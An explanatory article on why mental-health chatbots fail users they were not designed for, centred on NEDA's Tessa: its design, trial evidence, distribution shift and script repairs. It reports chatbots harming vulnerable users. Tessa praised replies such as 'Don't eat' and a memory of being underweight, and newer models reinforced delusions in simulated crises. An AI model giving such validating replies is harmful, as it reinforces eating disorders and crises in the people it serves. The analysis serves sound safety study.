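# Why mental-health chatbots fail people they were not designed for

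## How a mental-health chatbot is put together

A mental-health chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with someone about their mood, worries, eating or relationships, usually through a phone app or text messages. Some lead the user through a short course of exercises, while others let people talk about whatever is on their mind. Universities, charities and companies build them because a program can answer at any hour and costs little for each extra user. In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, after it gave weight-loss advice. Explaining a failure like this requires finding which part of the program caused it.

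Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly repeats the client's own words and gives little advice. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* dates ELIZA to 1966 and treats it as the start of conversational AI. The program searched each sentence for a keyword and put it into a ready-made question. In the example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a user who mentions trouble with their mother is asked to say more about her. ELIZA understood nothing about mothers or the user, but people still found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. He later opposed using chatbots to treat mental disorders.

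It is not clear how much newer programs add to ELIZA's trick. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment from a US organisation that rates technology for families, cites a head-to-head comparison in which ELIZA's users improved more than users of a purpose-built AI chatbot. The assessors suspect that any gains may come from structured engagement rather than generative AI.

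### One message from start to finish

Suppose someone is partway through a course on body image, and the program asks them to name something they like about themselves. They type, "Nothing, really. I'm tired of all this." The message is invented, but the parts of the chatbot it passes through are real. Tessa's are unusually easy to inspect because its makers described them in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022).

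Users reach a chatbot through an entry point, which sometimes includes a screening step. People reached Tessa by text message or Facebook Messenger, and the program asked for a user ID. The research team also ran a web survey that admitted people aged 18 to 30 who identified as female and whose answers showed a high level of concern about weight and shape. Anyone who screened positive for an existing eating disorder got information about treatment instead. Many consumer apps have no such screening. Common Sense Media found that Wysa, a self-help app with more than six million reported users, does not ask new users their age.

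The dialogue script contains the lines the program can send and the order in which it sends them. Tessa's script had an introduction and eight conversations, on subjects such as media images, critical comments and exercise. The writers limited each message to 160 characters, the length of a text, and the program sent no more than three short messages in a row so that new text stayed visible on a phone screen. After each open question, the script has a gap for the user's answer, followed by a scripted reply. The writer of the reply to "name something you like about yourself" probably expected an answer such as "my sense of humour".

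A classifier is software that sorts text into categories. Tessa's classifier sorted users' replies by tone into positive, negative and unsure, and the script had a different next line for each. It would probably label the invented message negative, and Tessa would then acknowledge that the question is hard, which is better than praising the user. But the script chooses its next line using only the label, so the user would get the same response whether they were bored with the course, worn out or in despair.

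The crisis module looks for signs of danger and, when it finds one, interrupts the normal conversation to ask about safety or give emergency contacts. The chatbot Tessa used the crisis module from the wider platform of X2AI, its developer, and particular keywords in a user's message triggered it. "I'm tired of all this" contains no obvious keyword, but a counsellor reading it would likely ask what "all this" meant.

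Some systems also contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Woebot Health, the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, distinguished between using a model to interpret the user's message and select a suitable passage written by a person, and using it to write the reply itself. The company allowed generated replies only in studies overseen by an ethics board. Developers who let a model write replies usually add one filter to catch worrying or off-topic messages from users and another to block inappropriate replies, such as a diagnosis.

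The last part is the human backup, if there is any. No one monitored Tessa in real time, and its introduction told users so. Alongside, an app that US school districts provide to pupils in grades 4 to 12, alerts school staff when a student expresses serious distress. At Sonar, another service for young people, trained coaches send every message, while software suggests wording and flags possible concerns. Passing a user from the chatbot to a person who can act is called a handover. In a system like Alongside's, a handover depends on all the earlier parts working, because staff will not hear about a message that the software fails to flag.

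### Scripted, generative and hybrid chatbots

A scripted chatbot, which much of the literature calls "rule-based", can send only replies written in advance, and it follows rules to choose among them. It might answer the invented message with "Great work! Let's go on to the next exercise." That reply would be harmless in most conversations but is wrong in this one, though its author can at least find it and change it.

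A generative chatbot uses a language model to write each reply during the conversation. It might send, "That sounds exhausting. Is it these exercises, or has everything felt heavy lately?" This is much closer to what a counsellor would ask, but nobody approved it. Nobody can review all the program's replies in advance, because it writes each one only after a user sends a message.

A hybrid chatbot combines a script with machine-learned parts, such as a tone classifier or a model that generates answers. For example, if the classifier marks a user's reply as negative, the chatbot might send a line its writers prepared for negative replies: "That can be a hard one. What would a good friend say about you?" Tessa was a hybrid by this definition, and Chan and colleagues also used the word.

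The hybrid label covers programs with very different risks, depending on whether machine learning picks the sentences or writes them. Woebot Health described its chatbot as resembling "a highly complex decision tree", with machine-learned classifiers helping to choose the path through it. Staff writers wrote every line and clinicians reviewed it. At worst, such a program sends an approved sentence at the wrong moment, which can still cause harm. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) reports that Wysa started out scripted and now, in its maker's phrase, runs generative AI "in a deterministic framework". A program that generates text inside a script can also send a sentence that no clinician has seen.

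Developers have been moving towards generated replies. One reason, according to Golden and Aboujaoude, is that language models cope better with long, emotional messages and extended exchanges, which often overwhelmed scripted systems and frustrated their users. They see the Woebot app's closure in 2025 as a sign of both this shift and uncertainty about regulation.

Scripted and generative programs imitate practitioners in different ways. For a script, people who know the work write down what a good practitioner would say at each point. Woebot Health also modelled the branching of the conversation on how clinicians make decisions, and for programs meant for clinical use, it had reviewers rate how closely the conversations followed established treatment. A generative program learns from examples instead. Chan and colleagues explain that developers can collect these from earlier chatbot conversations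 and select them using ratings from users and experts. This makes the conversation more fluid, but it requires a large, curated collection of examples and considerable technical skill. Most research teams have neither, which is why the Tessa team wrote its lines by hand, hoping that wide use would later supply enough transcripts for machine learning.

A scripted chatbot goes wrong when a user gives an answer its writers didn't foresee, and the mismatch is often obvious to anyone reading the transcript. A model that has seen few examples of a certain kind of user will still respond fluently to that user, so the gap in its training is harder to notice. Neither method of copying involves training on whether the user gets better.

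### What a chatbot is for, and for whom

Developers build these programs for different levels of need. Prevention is meant to keep people who are well, or at risk, from becoming ill. Tessa and Alongside are both prevention programs, and schools offer Alongside to everyone while their staff handle the students who need more. Self-help gives people techniques to use on their own. Wysa, for example, offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour. Treatment is meant to reduce the symptoms of a particular condition. One version of Woebot was an eight-week programme for mild to moderate depression after childbirth, and the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Anatomy of a Woebot (WB001)* describes the programme's patients as over 22 and already in ordinary care. Crisis care is for someone in immediate danger, who needs a person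 able to act at once.

These levels make different assumptions about the user's life outside the program. The writers of a prevention course can be cheerful about healthy habits because they assume that no reader is ill. Patients in the Woebot programme had a clinician, so the programme could leave a good deal to that clinician. People looking for help do not sort themselves by these levels. Several of the apps Common Sense Media examined had terms of service that ruled out crisis use or forbade harmful topics. The assessors tested them with simulated crises anyway, because a teenager in crisis can open the app whatever the terms say. Companies also blur the categories. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, suggest that some chatbots may already deliver what counts as therapy while their companies deny it to avoid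 regulators.

People may well also use a self-help app as treatment because it is the only thing available to them. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled adults who had used AI for advice about physical or mental health. Among those under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

A chatbot's intended users are the people its developers designed it for and tested it on. Tessa's were young women who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. Distribution shift is a difference between the users or conversations a system's design was based on and those it has in practice. For example, suppose a teacher writes a revision quiz for fourteen-year-olds, with a hint for every common mistake, and improves it over a term until it works well. Then a pupil's nine-year-old sister tries it. The quiz has not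 changed, but she makes mistakes the teacher never saw, so the hints don't help her.

The shift can come from a change in circumstances, even when the users are the same kind of people. Tessa had been in use since September 2019, before the pandemic, and its script included a challenge to post an unretouched photo on social media. When one user declined, writing "Not in this quarantine," the program sent its polite stock reply about starting with a smaller audience, which did not address the quarantine.

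Sharp, Torous and West (2023) wrote *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* after NEDA withdrew Tessa. They urged developers to consider carefully whom they were designing for, with attention to gender, language, race, age and other illnesses. They also warned against assuming that results from a scripted chatbot apply to an AI one, or that they still apply after a software upgrade. An upgrade weakens the evidence in much the same way as distribution shift, because the trial tested a pairing of program and user that no longer exists. It is not distribution shift in the strict sense, since the users may stay the same while the program changes.

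### How many people use them

Most surveys do not separate purpose-built apps from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. KFF's poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29. It was also higher among people without health insurance (30%) than among the insured (14%). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, asked specifically about emotional support and found a lower share, one in ten.

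The numbers are higher among young people, and rising. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026). Of these, 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. Of those who had asked, 63.3% had told no one.

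A much larger survey in England found far lower use. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.7% of 24,132 school and college students had used such tools for mental health support in the past year. The fieldwork ended in May 2025, which explains some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. The English survey asked where students had gone for mental health support and listed AI beside friends, websites and health services, whereas many other surveys ask people what they use AI for. A teenager who once typed a complaint about a bad day into ChatGPT could truthfully answer yes to the American question and no to the English one.

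Bodner and colleagues encountered this problem throughout their review, where estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their weighted average was 27%, but surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while the others averaged 35.8%. The lower figures look more trustworthy, and KFF's one in six is a reasonable working estimate for American adults.

The purpose-built apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT. Besides Wysa's six million, Alongside reports more than 100,000 students and Sonar more than 25,000 young people. These are the companies' own totals. Golden and Aboujaoude cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

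People who turn to chatbots also differ from the general public. In the English survey, students were more likely to use them if they had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, had ever harmed themselves or often felt lonely. In the American survey, 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot about it.

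## Who the trials tested and who came to use the chatbots

Before NEDA put Tessa on its website, the program's makers tested it in a randomised trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports the results for 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Hospitalist (2022), a news outlet for hospital doctors, 352 women got the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list. The researchers followed both groups for six months. The women's average age was 21, and about 85% of them were white.

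### What the Tessa trial found

The researchers mainly wanted to change two risk factors for eating disorders: worry about weight and shape, and thin-ideal internalization (adopting the thin body of advertising and social media as a personal standard). The chatbot slightly reduced the worry but had no effect on the internalization.

| Outcome, chatbot against waiting list | Three months | Six months |
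|---|---|---|
| Weight and shape concerns | d = −0.20 (p = .03) | d = −0.19 (p = .04) |
| Thin-ideal internalization | no difference | no difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 (p = .003) | no significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | no difference | no difference |
| Odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59) |

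Here d is the gap between the two groups' average changes divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual women differ. A d of −0.20 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 56% chance of having improved more than a randomly chosen woman from the other group, where 50% would mean no effect. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the chatbot did nothing, and researchers usually accept anything below .05. Because the trial had two main outcomes, a strict correction would lower that threshold to .025, and neither result for weight and shape concerns would meet it.

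The odds in the last row make the effect look larger than it is. Odds are the number of women who stay well divided by the number who don't. If 90 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed free of a clinical disorder (an invented figure), their odds would be 9 to 1. Multiplying by 2.13 gives about 19 to 1, or 95 women in 100. Five fewer cases of a dangerous illness per hundred women would still be a very good result for a text-message course.

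There are two reasons to be cautious about the results even for the women in the trial. The trial found no effect on belief in the thin ideal, although challenging that ideal is one of the course's main subjects. It also compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is a weak test. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, told The Hospitalist that the design was "very preliminary" because a comparison with nothing cannot show whether the chatbot works better than other kinds of help. Tessa's course came from an older web program, Student Bodies, whose human moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which Student Bodies worked better with some human guidance than without it. The Tessa trial did not compare the chatbot with either version.

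Still, the trial was reasonably sized and gives modest support for offering Tessa to women like those who took part.

### The entry rules

Body Positive, the course Tessa delivered, was only for at-risk women aged 18 to 30, and the team used two questionnaires to select them. The first was the Weight Concerns Scale, which has five questions and is scored from 0 to 100. Women who scored 47 or above counted as high risk. The team then used the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder screen to check for existing disorders, and excluded anyone who screened positive, even if only for a milder, "subclinical" form.

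A prevention trial has to exclude people who already have the illness it aims to prevent. Trials can also exclude people for medical reasons. *Exploring Social Media Recruitment Strategies and Preliminary Acceptability of an mHealth Tool* studied a digital tool for teenagers with eating disorders. The study accepted teenagers with any of several disorders but excluded anyone who screened positive for anorexia, because they might need closer medical monitoring than a digital tool can provide.

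No screen catches everyone. The share of true cases it catches is its sensitivity, which Chan and colleagues give as 0.90 for anorexia and only 0.55 for purging disorder, an illness related to bulimia but without the binges. So if 100 people with anorexia apply, about 10 get in. If 100 people with purging disorder apply, about 45 get in, though the real number may be somewhat lower because the screen might flag some of them for a different disorder. Without a screen, all 100 get in, whichever illness they have.

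False alarms matter less here than missed cases. Specificity was lowest, at 0.78, for the milder form of binge eating disorder, so the screen would wrongly flag about 22 of every 100 people who don't have it. Those people lose a place on the course and receive a referral they didn't need.

These rules applied to the trial, but people could use the chatbot without being screened. Between September 2019 and May 2020, while the team was still correcting the script, 2,409 people exchanged messages with Tessa. Only 210 of them had completed the screening survey, and the other 2,199 (91%) came through social media. Because some users were anonymous, Chan and colleagues could not describe the whole group by age, gender or other characteristics.

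### Whom NEDA offered it to

In February 2022, when the trial had just been published, the plan for Tessa already covered a wider group of people than the trial had. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the study, told The Hospitalist that NEDA had agreed to put the chatbot on its website. According to the article, NEDA would offer it both to people at high risk of an eating disorder and to people who screened positive for having one, a group the trial had excluded. Fitzsimmons-Craft hoped to launch within weeks and expected the program to reach tens of thousands of people almost at once.

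That description of the plan is a reporter's paraphrase and might be careless, but later accounts are consistent with it. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, published in 2023 with NPR and Michigan Radio, describes Tessa as a program for people with eating disorders who never receive treatment. By then NEDA was also preparing to close its helpline, and the chair of its board told the staff to expect "a transition to Tessa". Anyone who might have contacted the helpline was now a possible user of Tessa.

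The makers' argument for the program may have made this drift easier. Chan and colleagues begin by noting that fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder get treatment, and they present prevention as a way to help close the gap. Prevention can do that by reducing the number of people who need treatment, but the course excludes people who are already ill, so it cannot treat those now going without care. A reader who remembers the 20% and forgets the entry rules could think Tessa was built for people with untreated eating disorders.

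### The people who came to NEDA

Nearly 70,000 people used NEDA's helpline in 2022. KFF Health News reports that demand had more than doubled since before the pandemic and stayed high after the lockdowns, and that cases remained severe. One volunteer, a 20-year-old student, remembered a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had not believed her when she told them about her eating disorder. The volunteer said many users came back repeatedly because they had no one else to talk to. NEDA's managers described the helpline as a referral centre, not a crisis line, but people in crisis contacted it anyway.

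Much better numbers exist for another part of NEDA's website, a public screening questionnaire that the Tessa team also used. D'Adamo, Smolar and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder*, analysed the answers of 50,082 American adults who completed it during 2022. Only 9.6% were in the "at risk" category from which the trial drew its participants. Another 4.7% were at low or no risk, and the remaining 86% screened positive for a probable eating disorder.

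The 9.6% figure overstates the share of people who would have qualified for the trial, because it includes men and older people. About 86% of the at-risk group were women. In the whole group, 36% were aged 18 to 24 and 28% were 25 to 34. If age and gender are unrelated within the group, between 3% and 5% of everyone who took the screen would have qualified.

The other figures also describe people a prevention course is not designed for. About 37% of all respondents, and 56.5% of those with probable anorexia, reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Fewer than 3% of those who screened positive for a disorder were in treatment for one.

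The study's respondents were people who took an eating-disorder screen, not Tessa's users, and the numbers need careful interpretation. People take such a screen because they are already worried, some of the positive results will be false, and the study excluded everyone under 18. But NEDA planned to offer Tessa to people based on their screening results, so the study gives a fair picture of the people who would be offered it. Three of the study's authors had also worked on Tessa, and a fourth, Lauren Smolar, was a NEDA vice president. The paper appeared after Tessa's withdrawal, but the group had published an earlier analysis of the screen's respondents in 2019.

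Screening people before they reached the chatbot would have helped less than it did in the trial. Suppose 1,000 people arrive in the proportions D'Adamo and colleagues found, and that all of those results were correct, so 860 are ill and 140 are not. A screen with a sensitivity of 0.80 stops 688 of the ill people and admits 172. With a specificity of 0.90, it also admits 126 of the others. Of the 298 people admitted, 58% are ill, even though the screen is about as accurate as such screens are. A trial that recruits mostly healthy people can rely on such a screen, but an organisation whose visitors are mostly ill needs a chatbot that is safe for the ill people the screen misses.

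### How a good trial and a bad deployment fit together

The average harm a chatbot does depends on who is using it. Divide the users into groups, and let *s* be each group's share of all users and *h* the proportion of that group who come to harm. Then:

**average harm = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + …**

or, in the usual notation, Σ sᵢhᵢ.

As an illustration with invented rates, the chatbot might harm 1% of people who are only at risk of an eating disorder and 10% of people who already have one. In a well-screened trial, perhaps 98% of participants are only at risk and 2% already have an eating disorder despite the screening. The average harm rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.2%. In a chatbot group of 352 women, that is about four people, and a real benefit to the others would easily outweigh that harm in the results.

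If the same program were given to people in the proportions of NEDA's screen, with 14% not ill and 86% ill, the average rate of harm would be 0.14 × 1% + 0.86 × 10%, or about 8.7%. Harm would be more than seven times as common, even though the script is the same. The trial result is still correct for the women it describes.

Running the trial more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because a trial cannot establish how often harm occurs in a group it excludes. Two per cent of 352 is seven women. Even if none of the seven was harmed, the true harm rate for people like them could be as high as one in three, by the usual 95% standard.

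Nobody measured how often Tessa's original course harmed ill users, and the rate may have been low. There was also a case for letting them in, since almost none of the people who screened positive were in treatment and the helpline could take six to eleven days to answer a message. Someone at NEDA could reasonably have thought that a gentle course on body image was better than no help. That may be true, but testing it required a trial that included ill people, so the Tessa trial could not settle the question.

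The formula also separates failures caused by new users, who change the shares, from failures caused by changes to the program, which alter the harm rates. Tessa had both new users and a changed program, since its operator added generated answers before the events that led to its withdrawal in 2023.

### Who is missing from the wider evidence

A meta-analysis cannot show how chatbots affect people whom none of its trials enrolled, though averaging many trials may smooth out the peculiarities of any single one. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, published in November 2025, pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults, with 5,929 participants in total. Chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 on the same kind of scale as Tessa's d, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.46. Removing any one study barely changed the result. One test suggested that some disappointing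 trials had gone unpublished, but the standard correction made little difference.

That is a respectable result for young people with anxiety or depression. Eighteen of the studies measured anxiety and 17 measured depression, but only two measured substance use and only one measured eating disorders. A charity that used the overall figure as evidence for an eating-disorder chatbot would be relying almost entirely on studies that didn't measure eating disorders.

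Sometimes the reviewers themselves exclude people. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, which compares scripted with generative programs, left out children under 14, people at risk of suicide and people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The reviewers cite ethical restrictions and the need for a guardian's consent as reasons for excluding children. Each exclusion is easy to defend, and trials of these groups may exist, but the review's pooled average does not cover them. The helpline's 11-year-old would have been excluded on two grounds.

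Average symptom scores can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* pooled only randomised trials that measured problems such as depression, anxiety or stress. That is a sound way to find out whether a program helps on the whole, but the average can still look good when nine people improve a little and one gets much worse.

The many favourable reviews together provide less evidence than they seem to. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that many of them draw on the same trials, perhaps because there are so few. The overlap was modest, but it gives extra weight to the countries and kinds of participant in the shared trials. The review also found the evidence on long-term results inadequate.

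### A chatbot with no entry rules

Tessa was at least designed for particular users. People use ChatGPT for homework, recipes and code, so on any given day some of its users will be in serious trouble, even though no one planned for them as a group.

Golden and Aboujaoude's figure for suicidal planning, 0.15% of weekly users, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% is 560,000 people. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

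These figures are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because rare events are hard to count. Among a million users of whom 1,500 are in danger, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would find 1,350 of those in danger and also flag 9,985 people who are fine. Counting the flags would give a share of 1.1% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates and says they may change materially as its methods improve. The company's next detailed account, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes such cases as rare and gives no new estimates of how common they are.

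Vulnerable people made up most of NEDA's audience, so a harmful program would soon show up in the average. They are such a small fraction of ChatGPT's users that even terrible treatment of them would barely change the average. For a service of this size, it makes more sense to multiply the formula by the number of users and look at the total.

Harm rates seem to be falling. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models, and published the results in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these rates do not show how often this happens among the public. OpenAI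 gives the same warning about its own tests, in which an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. The remaining 9% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning got a bad answer.

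## Prewritten replies to unexpected answers

Tessa's makers reviewed its conversations and published many of the bad exchanges, which show what went wrong, while harm rates show only how often a chatbot fails. Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with about 105,000 messages from the program. Most of these users had never taken the screening survey, so some were probably already ill.

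For each open question, Tessa's writers had to guess what people would say and prepare a fixed reply that suited every answer. For example, Tessa asked users to commit to a month without "fat talk", meaning negative remarks about their own or other people's bodies. The writers expected a yes, so when one user typed "Haha", the program replied "Wonderful!" and suggested telling their friends about the commitment.

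That mismatch was harmless. The writers had filled the script with praise to encourage people to continue, as the human moderators of the older web course had done. After some other answers, though, such praise was not harmless.

### Praise for the wrong answer

One of Tessa's exercises asked users to write about a time when they felt best about their body. The chatbot then congratulated them on recalling a moment of confidence and added, "let's keep working on making you feel this good more often." Whoever wrote this reply seems to have assumed that every user had such a memory and that it would be a healthy one. One user had answered that they felt best when they were underweight, so the reply amounted to praise for being underweight and an offer to help them feel that way again. Another user, who had never felt good about their body, received the same congratulations.

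Tessa also asked users to set a small goal for healthy eating. The writer assumed that any goal would be at least harmless, so the reply praised the user's effort whatever the goal was. When one user wrote, "Don't eat," Tessa told them to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". This is worse than the exchange about being underweight because this user was stating a plan rather than describing the past. Praise is also especially risky here because people with eating disorders name pride as one of their main reasons for restricting food, according to *Adapting a neuroscience-informed intervention to alter reward mechanisms of anorexia nervosa*.

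When Tessa asked users to list some of their good qualities, one replied that they hated their appearance, had a bad personality and had no friends or achievements, and that their family didn't like them. The writer had expected a list of strengths, so Tessa sent "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" and moved on to the next topic. The reply makes clear to an unhappy person that their answer had no effect, although it doesn't reward a dangerous behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bad experience like this could demoralise people or delay their search for help.

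Praise is a particular concern because it can reinforce the behaviour it follows, making that behaviour more likely to happen again. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa* (Conceição, Garcia-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 studies and described how this could happen in anorexia. In this account, approval from other people first rewards food restriction, and with enough repetition the restriction becomes a habit that continues without approval and despite the damage it does. The habit part is unsettled, and one experiment in the review found no difference between patients and healthy people.

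The part about approval matches what patients remember. In *Between shame, control, and survival*, an interview study of young Chinese women with eating disorders, participants recalled that family and friends praised their early weight loss, which made them more determined to stay thin. *Anorexia Nervosa in U.S. Hispanic/Latino Populations* warns that praise for weight loss may reinforce restriction or delay recognition of the illness in any patient.

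These sources describe praise from people, and a prewritten reply from a program probably matters less than a compliment from a parent. Chan and colleagues did not follow up the users in the transcripts, so we don't know how much harm the praise did. But the replies supported the belief that thinner is better, which Tessa was supposed to weaken.

In a 2023 article on ethics, Sharp and colleagues cited the "great qualities" exchange as evidence that Tessa was "not truly rule-based", because it contained a machine-learned classifier. But according to Chan and colleagues, one standard reply caused the problem, and the classifier was part of the repair. A purely scripted chatbot could therefore have made the same mistake.

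### The repairs and their costs

The team's simplest repair was to cut most uses of "Great!" and "Wonderful!" and write more neutral lines in a warm tone. After a user set an eating goal, Tessa now sent "Thanks for taking the time to think about this," which acknowledges the effort without praising the goal. But a user who typed "Don't eat" would still get thanks and then the next part of the course, whereas a counsellor would have asked about the statement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new line leaves the dangerous statement unanswered.

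Neutral wording also makes replies worse for everyone else. A user who sets a sensible goal gets a flatter response, because wording that has to be safe after every possible answer can't say much about any of them. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* observes that scripted systems often end up sending "generic, insubstantial comforting phrases".

For some questions, the team used the tone classifier to choose between several replies. When a user answered the question about good qualities with self-hatred, the program now replied that such qualities can be hard to remember and suggested thinking of something positive that a person who knows them well would say. This was an improvement, but the writers had to produce several replies instead of one, and the classifier made mistakes. When Tessa challenged users to post an unretouched photo and some answered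 "No, sorry," the classifier labelled the refusal as positive and the program replied "Great!"

A more accurate classifier would not solve the whole problem, because a message's tone can differ from its meaning. If someone writes happily about having been underweight, even a perfect classifier will label the message positive, and the chatbot will send the reply its writers prepared for good news.

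The team also removed keyword commands, which X2AI's platform ran whenever certain phrases appeared. When asked how they could respond to negative talk about bodies, one user sensibly typed, "I could change the subject." That phrase was also a command, so Tessa abandoned the exercise and offered to do something different. Another user quoted a swear word they would normally use on a brother who mocked their stomach, and Tessa asked them to continue respectfully. The team switched off everything except the course content and the crisis module, which had false alarms of its own. Users who really want to change the subject can no longer do it by saying so.

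Users' own questions were harder to handle. After Tessa advised people to notice when they were hungry or full, one user asked whether to eat when hungry or follow a set pattern of meals, and pointed out that "those aren't the same". Tessa replied with a picture of a hunger scale. The team reworded some prompts to make them clearer. For questions the script couldn't handle, they added lines saying that the program had no good answer and asking the user to return to its last message. These lines are honest and keep the course moving, but they leave the user's question unanswered.

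Some changes caused new faults. In January 2020 the team added an automatic reminder for people who had not entered a user ID, and the function for stopping messages then broke. One person typed "STOP" and "GO AWAY" and confirmed that they wanted no more contact, but still received another reminder. The exchange continued for 18 more lines before they left.

### What the review involved

Seven of the authors divided up the transcripts each month from December 2019 to May 2020. Each received about 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month and needed no more than two hours to read them. The team spent at most 60 hours reading and held eight one-hour meetings to discuss solutions. Making the changes took additional time. The whole process takes little time compared with running a trial, and any organisation that operates a chatbot could do it.

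The reviewers also read very quickly. Sixty hours for roughly 157,000 lines is about 1.4 seconds a line, or four seconds for each user comment if they skipped everything the program sent. A reader can notice praise after "Don't eat" at that speed, but would probably miss some subtler mismatches. The reviewers had no scoring guide for what counted as a problem, and the team did not measure how closely the reviewers agreed with each other.

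From 10 March 2020 onwards, after many of the repairs, the team read 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. This is good evidence of progress on loops and misdirected conversations. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the reviewers decided what counted as an error and had already accepted a reply to "Don't eat" that ignored its meaning.

Chan and colleagues say they don't know whether users needed the changes or benefited from them. They justify the changes by face validity, meaning that the new replies look more appropriate to a sensible reader, and by the hope that fewer people would leave in frustration. They did not compare the course's effect, or people's experience of it, before and after the changes.

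### How the possible conversations multiply

A longer script gives its writers far more to anticipate. Suppose each open question can receive three kinds of answer: positive, negative or unsure. One question allows three different conversations, two allow nine, and three allow 27. With eight questions there are 6,561. In general, *n* questions with *k* kinds of answer each allow

**kⁿ possible conversations.**

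No team writes 6,561 conversations, so the usual solution is to write a separate reply to each kind of answer and then bring everyone back to the same next question. Eight questions with three kinds of answer each then need only 24 replies (3 × 8). The number stays small because what comes next doesn't depend on what the user said earlier. Someone who plans not to eat moves on to the same lesson about exercise as everyone else, because a lesson that took the plan into account would require another version of the script.

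The chance of getting at least one unsuitable reply also grows with the length of the conversation. Tessa's users sent about 22 comments each on average. If 98% of replies were suitable (an invented figure) and mistakes were independent, a user who received 22 replies would have about a 36% chance (1 − 0.98²²) of getting at least one unsuitable reply. Improving the script until 99.5% of replies were suitable would reduce that to about 10%.

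In practice the mistakes would be concentrated among certain users. Most of the intended users might have a smooth conversation, while a person with an eating disorder might give one answer after another that the writers never considered.

A generative chatbot doesn't need every reply written in advance, and it seems to understand people better. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared scripted and generative versions of Woebot in a two-week trial with 160 adults. All the authors worked for Woebot Health. Users confirmed that the scripted version had correctly understood their problem in 178 of 258 cases (69%), compared with 286 of 292 (98%) for the generative version, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

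Generative chatbots can also give misplaced encouragement. When a user in the same trial wrote only that they felt hungover, the generative version replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories." *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) cites pilot studies in which users of language-model chatbots for eating disorders reported validation that ignored the context.

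### Scripted chatbots that did better

Some teams kept fixed replies but narrowed what the program does. ED ESSI, a scripted chatbot from Monash University in Australia, is for people on waiting lists for eating-disorder treatment. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues developed it with seven psychologists and ten people who had recovered from an eating disorder (*Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, 2025). Both groups strongly supported using only prewritten replies, and some mentioned Tessa's later weight-loss advice as a reason for caution.

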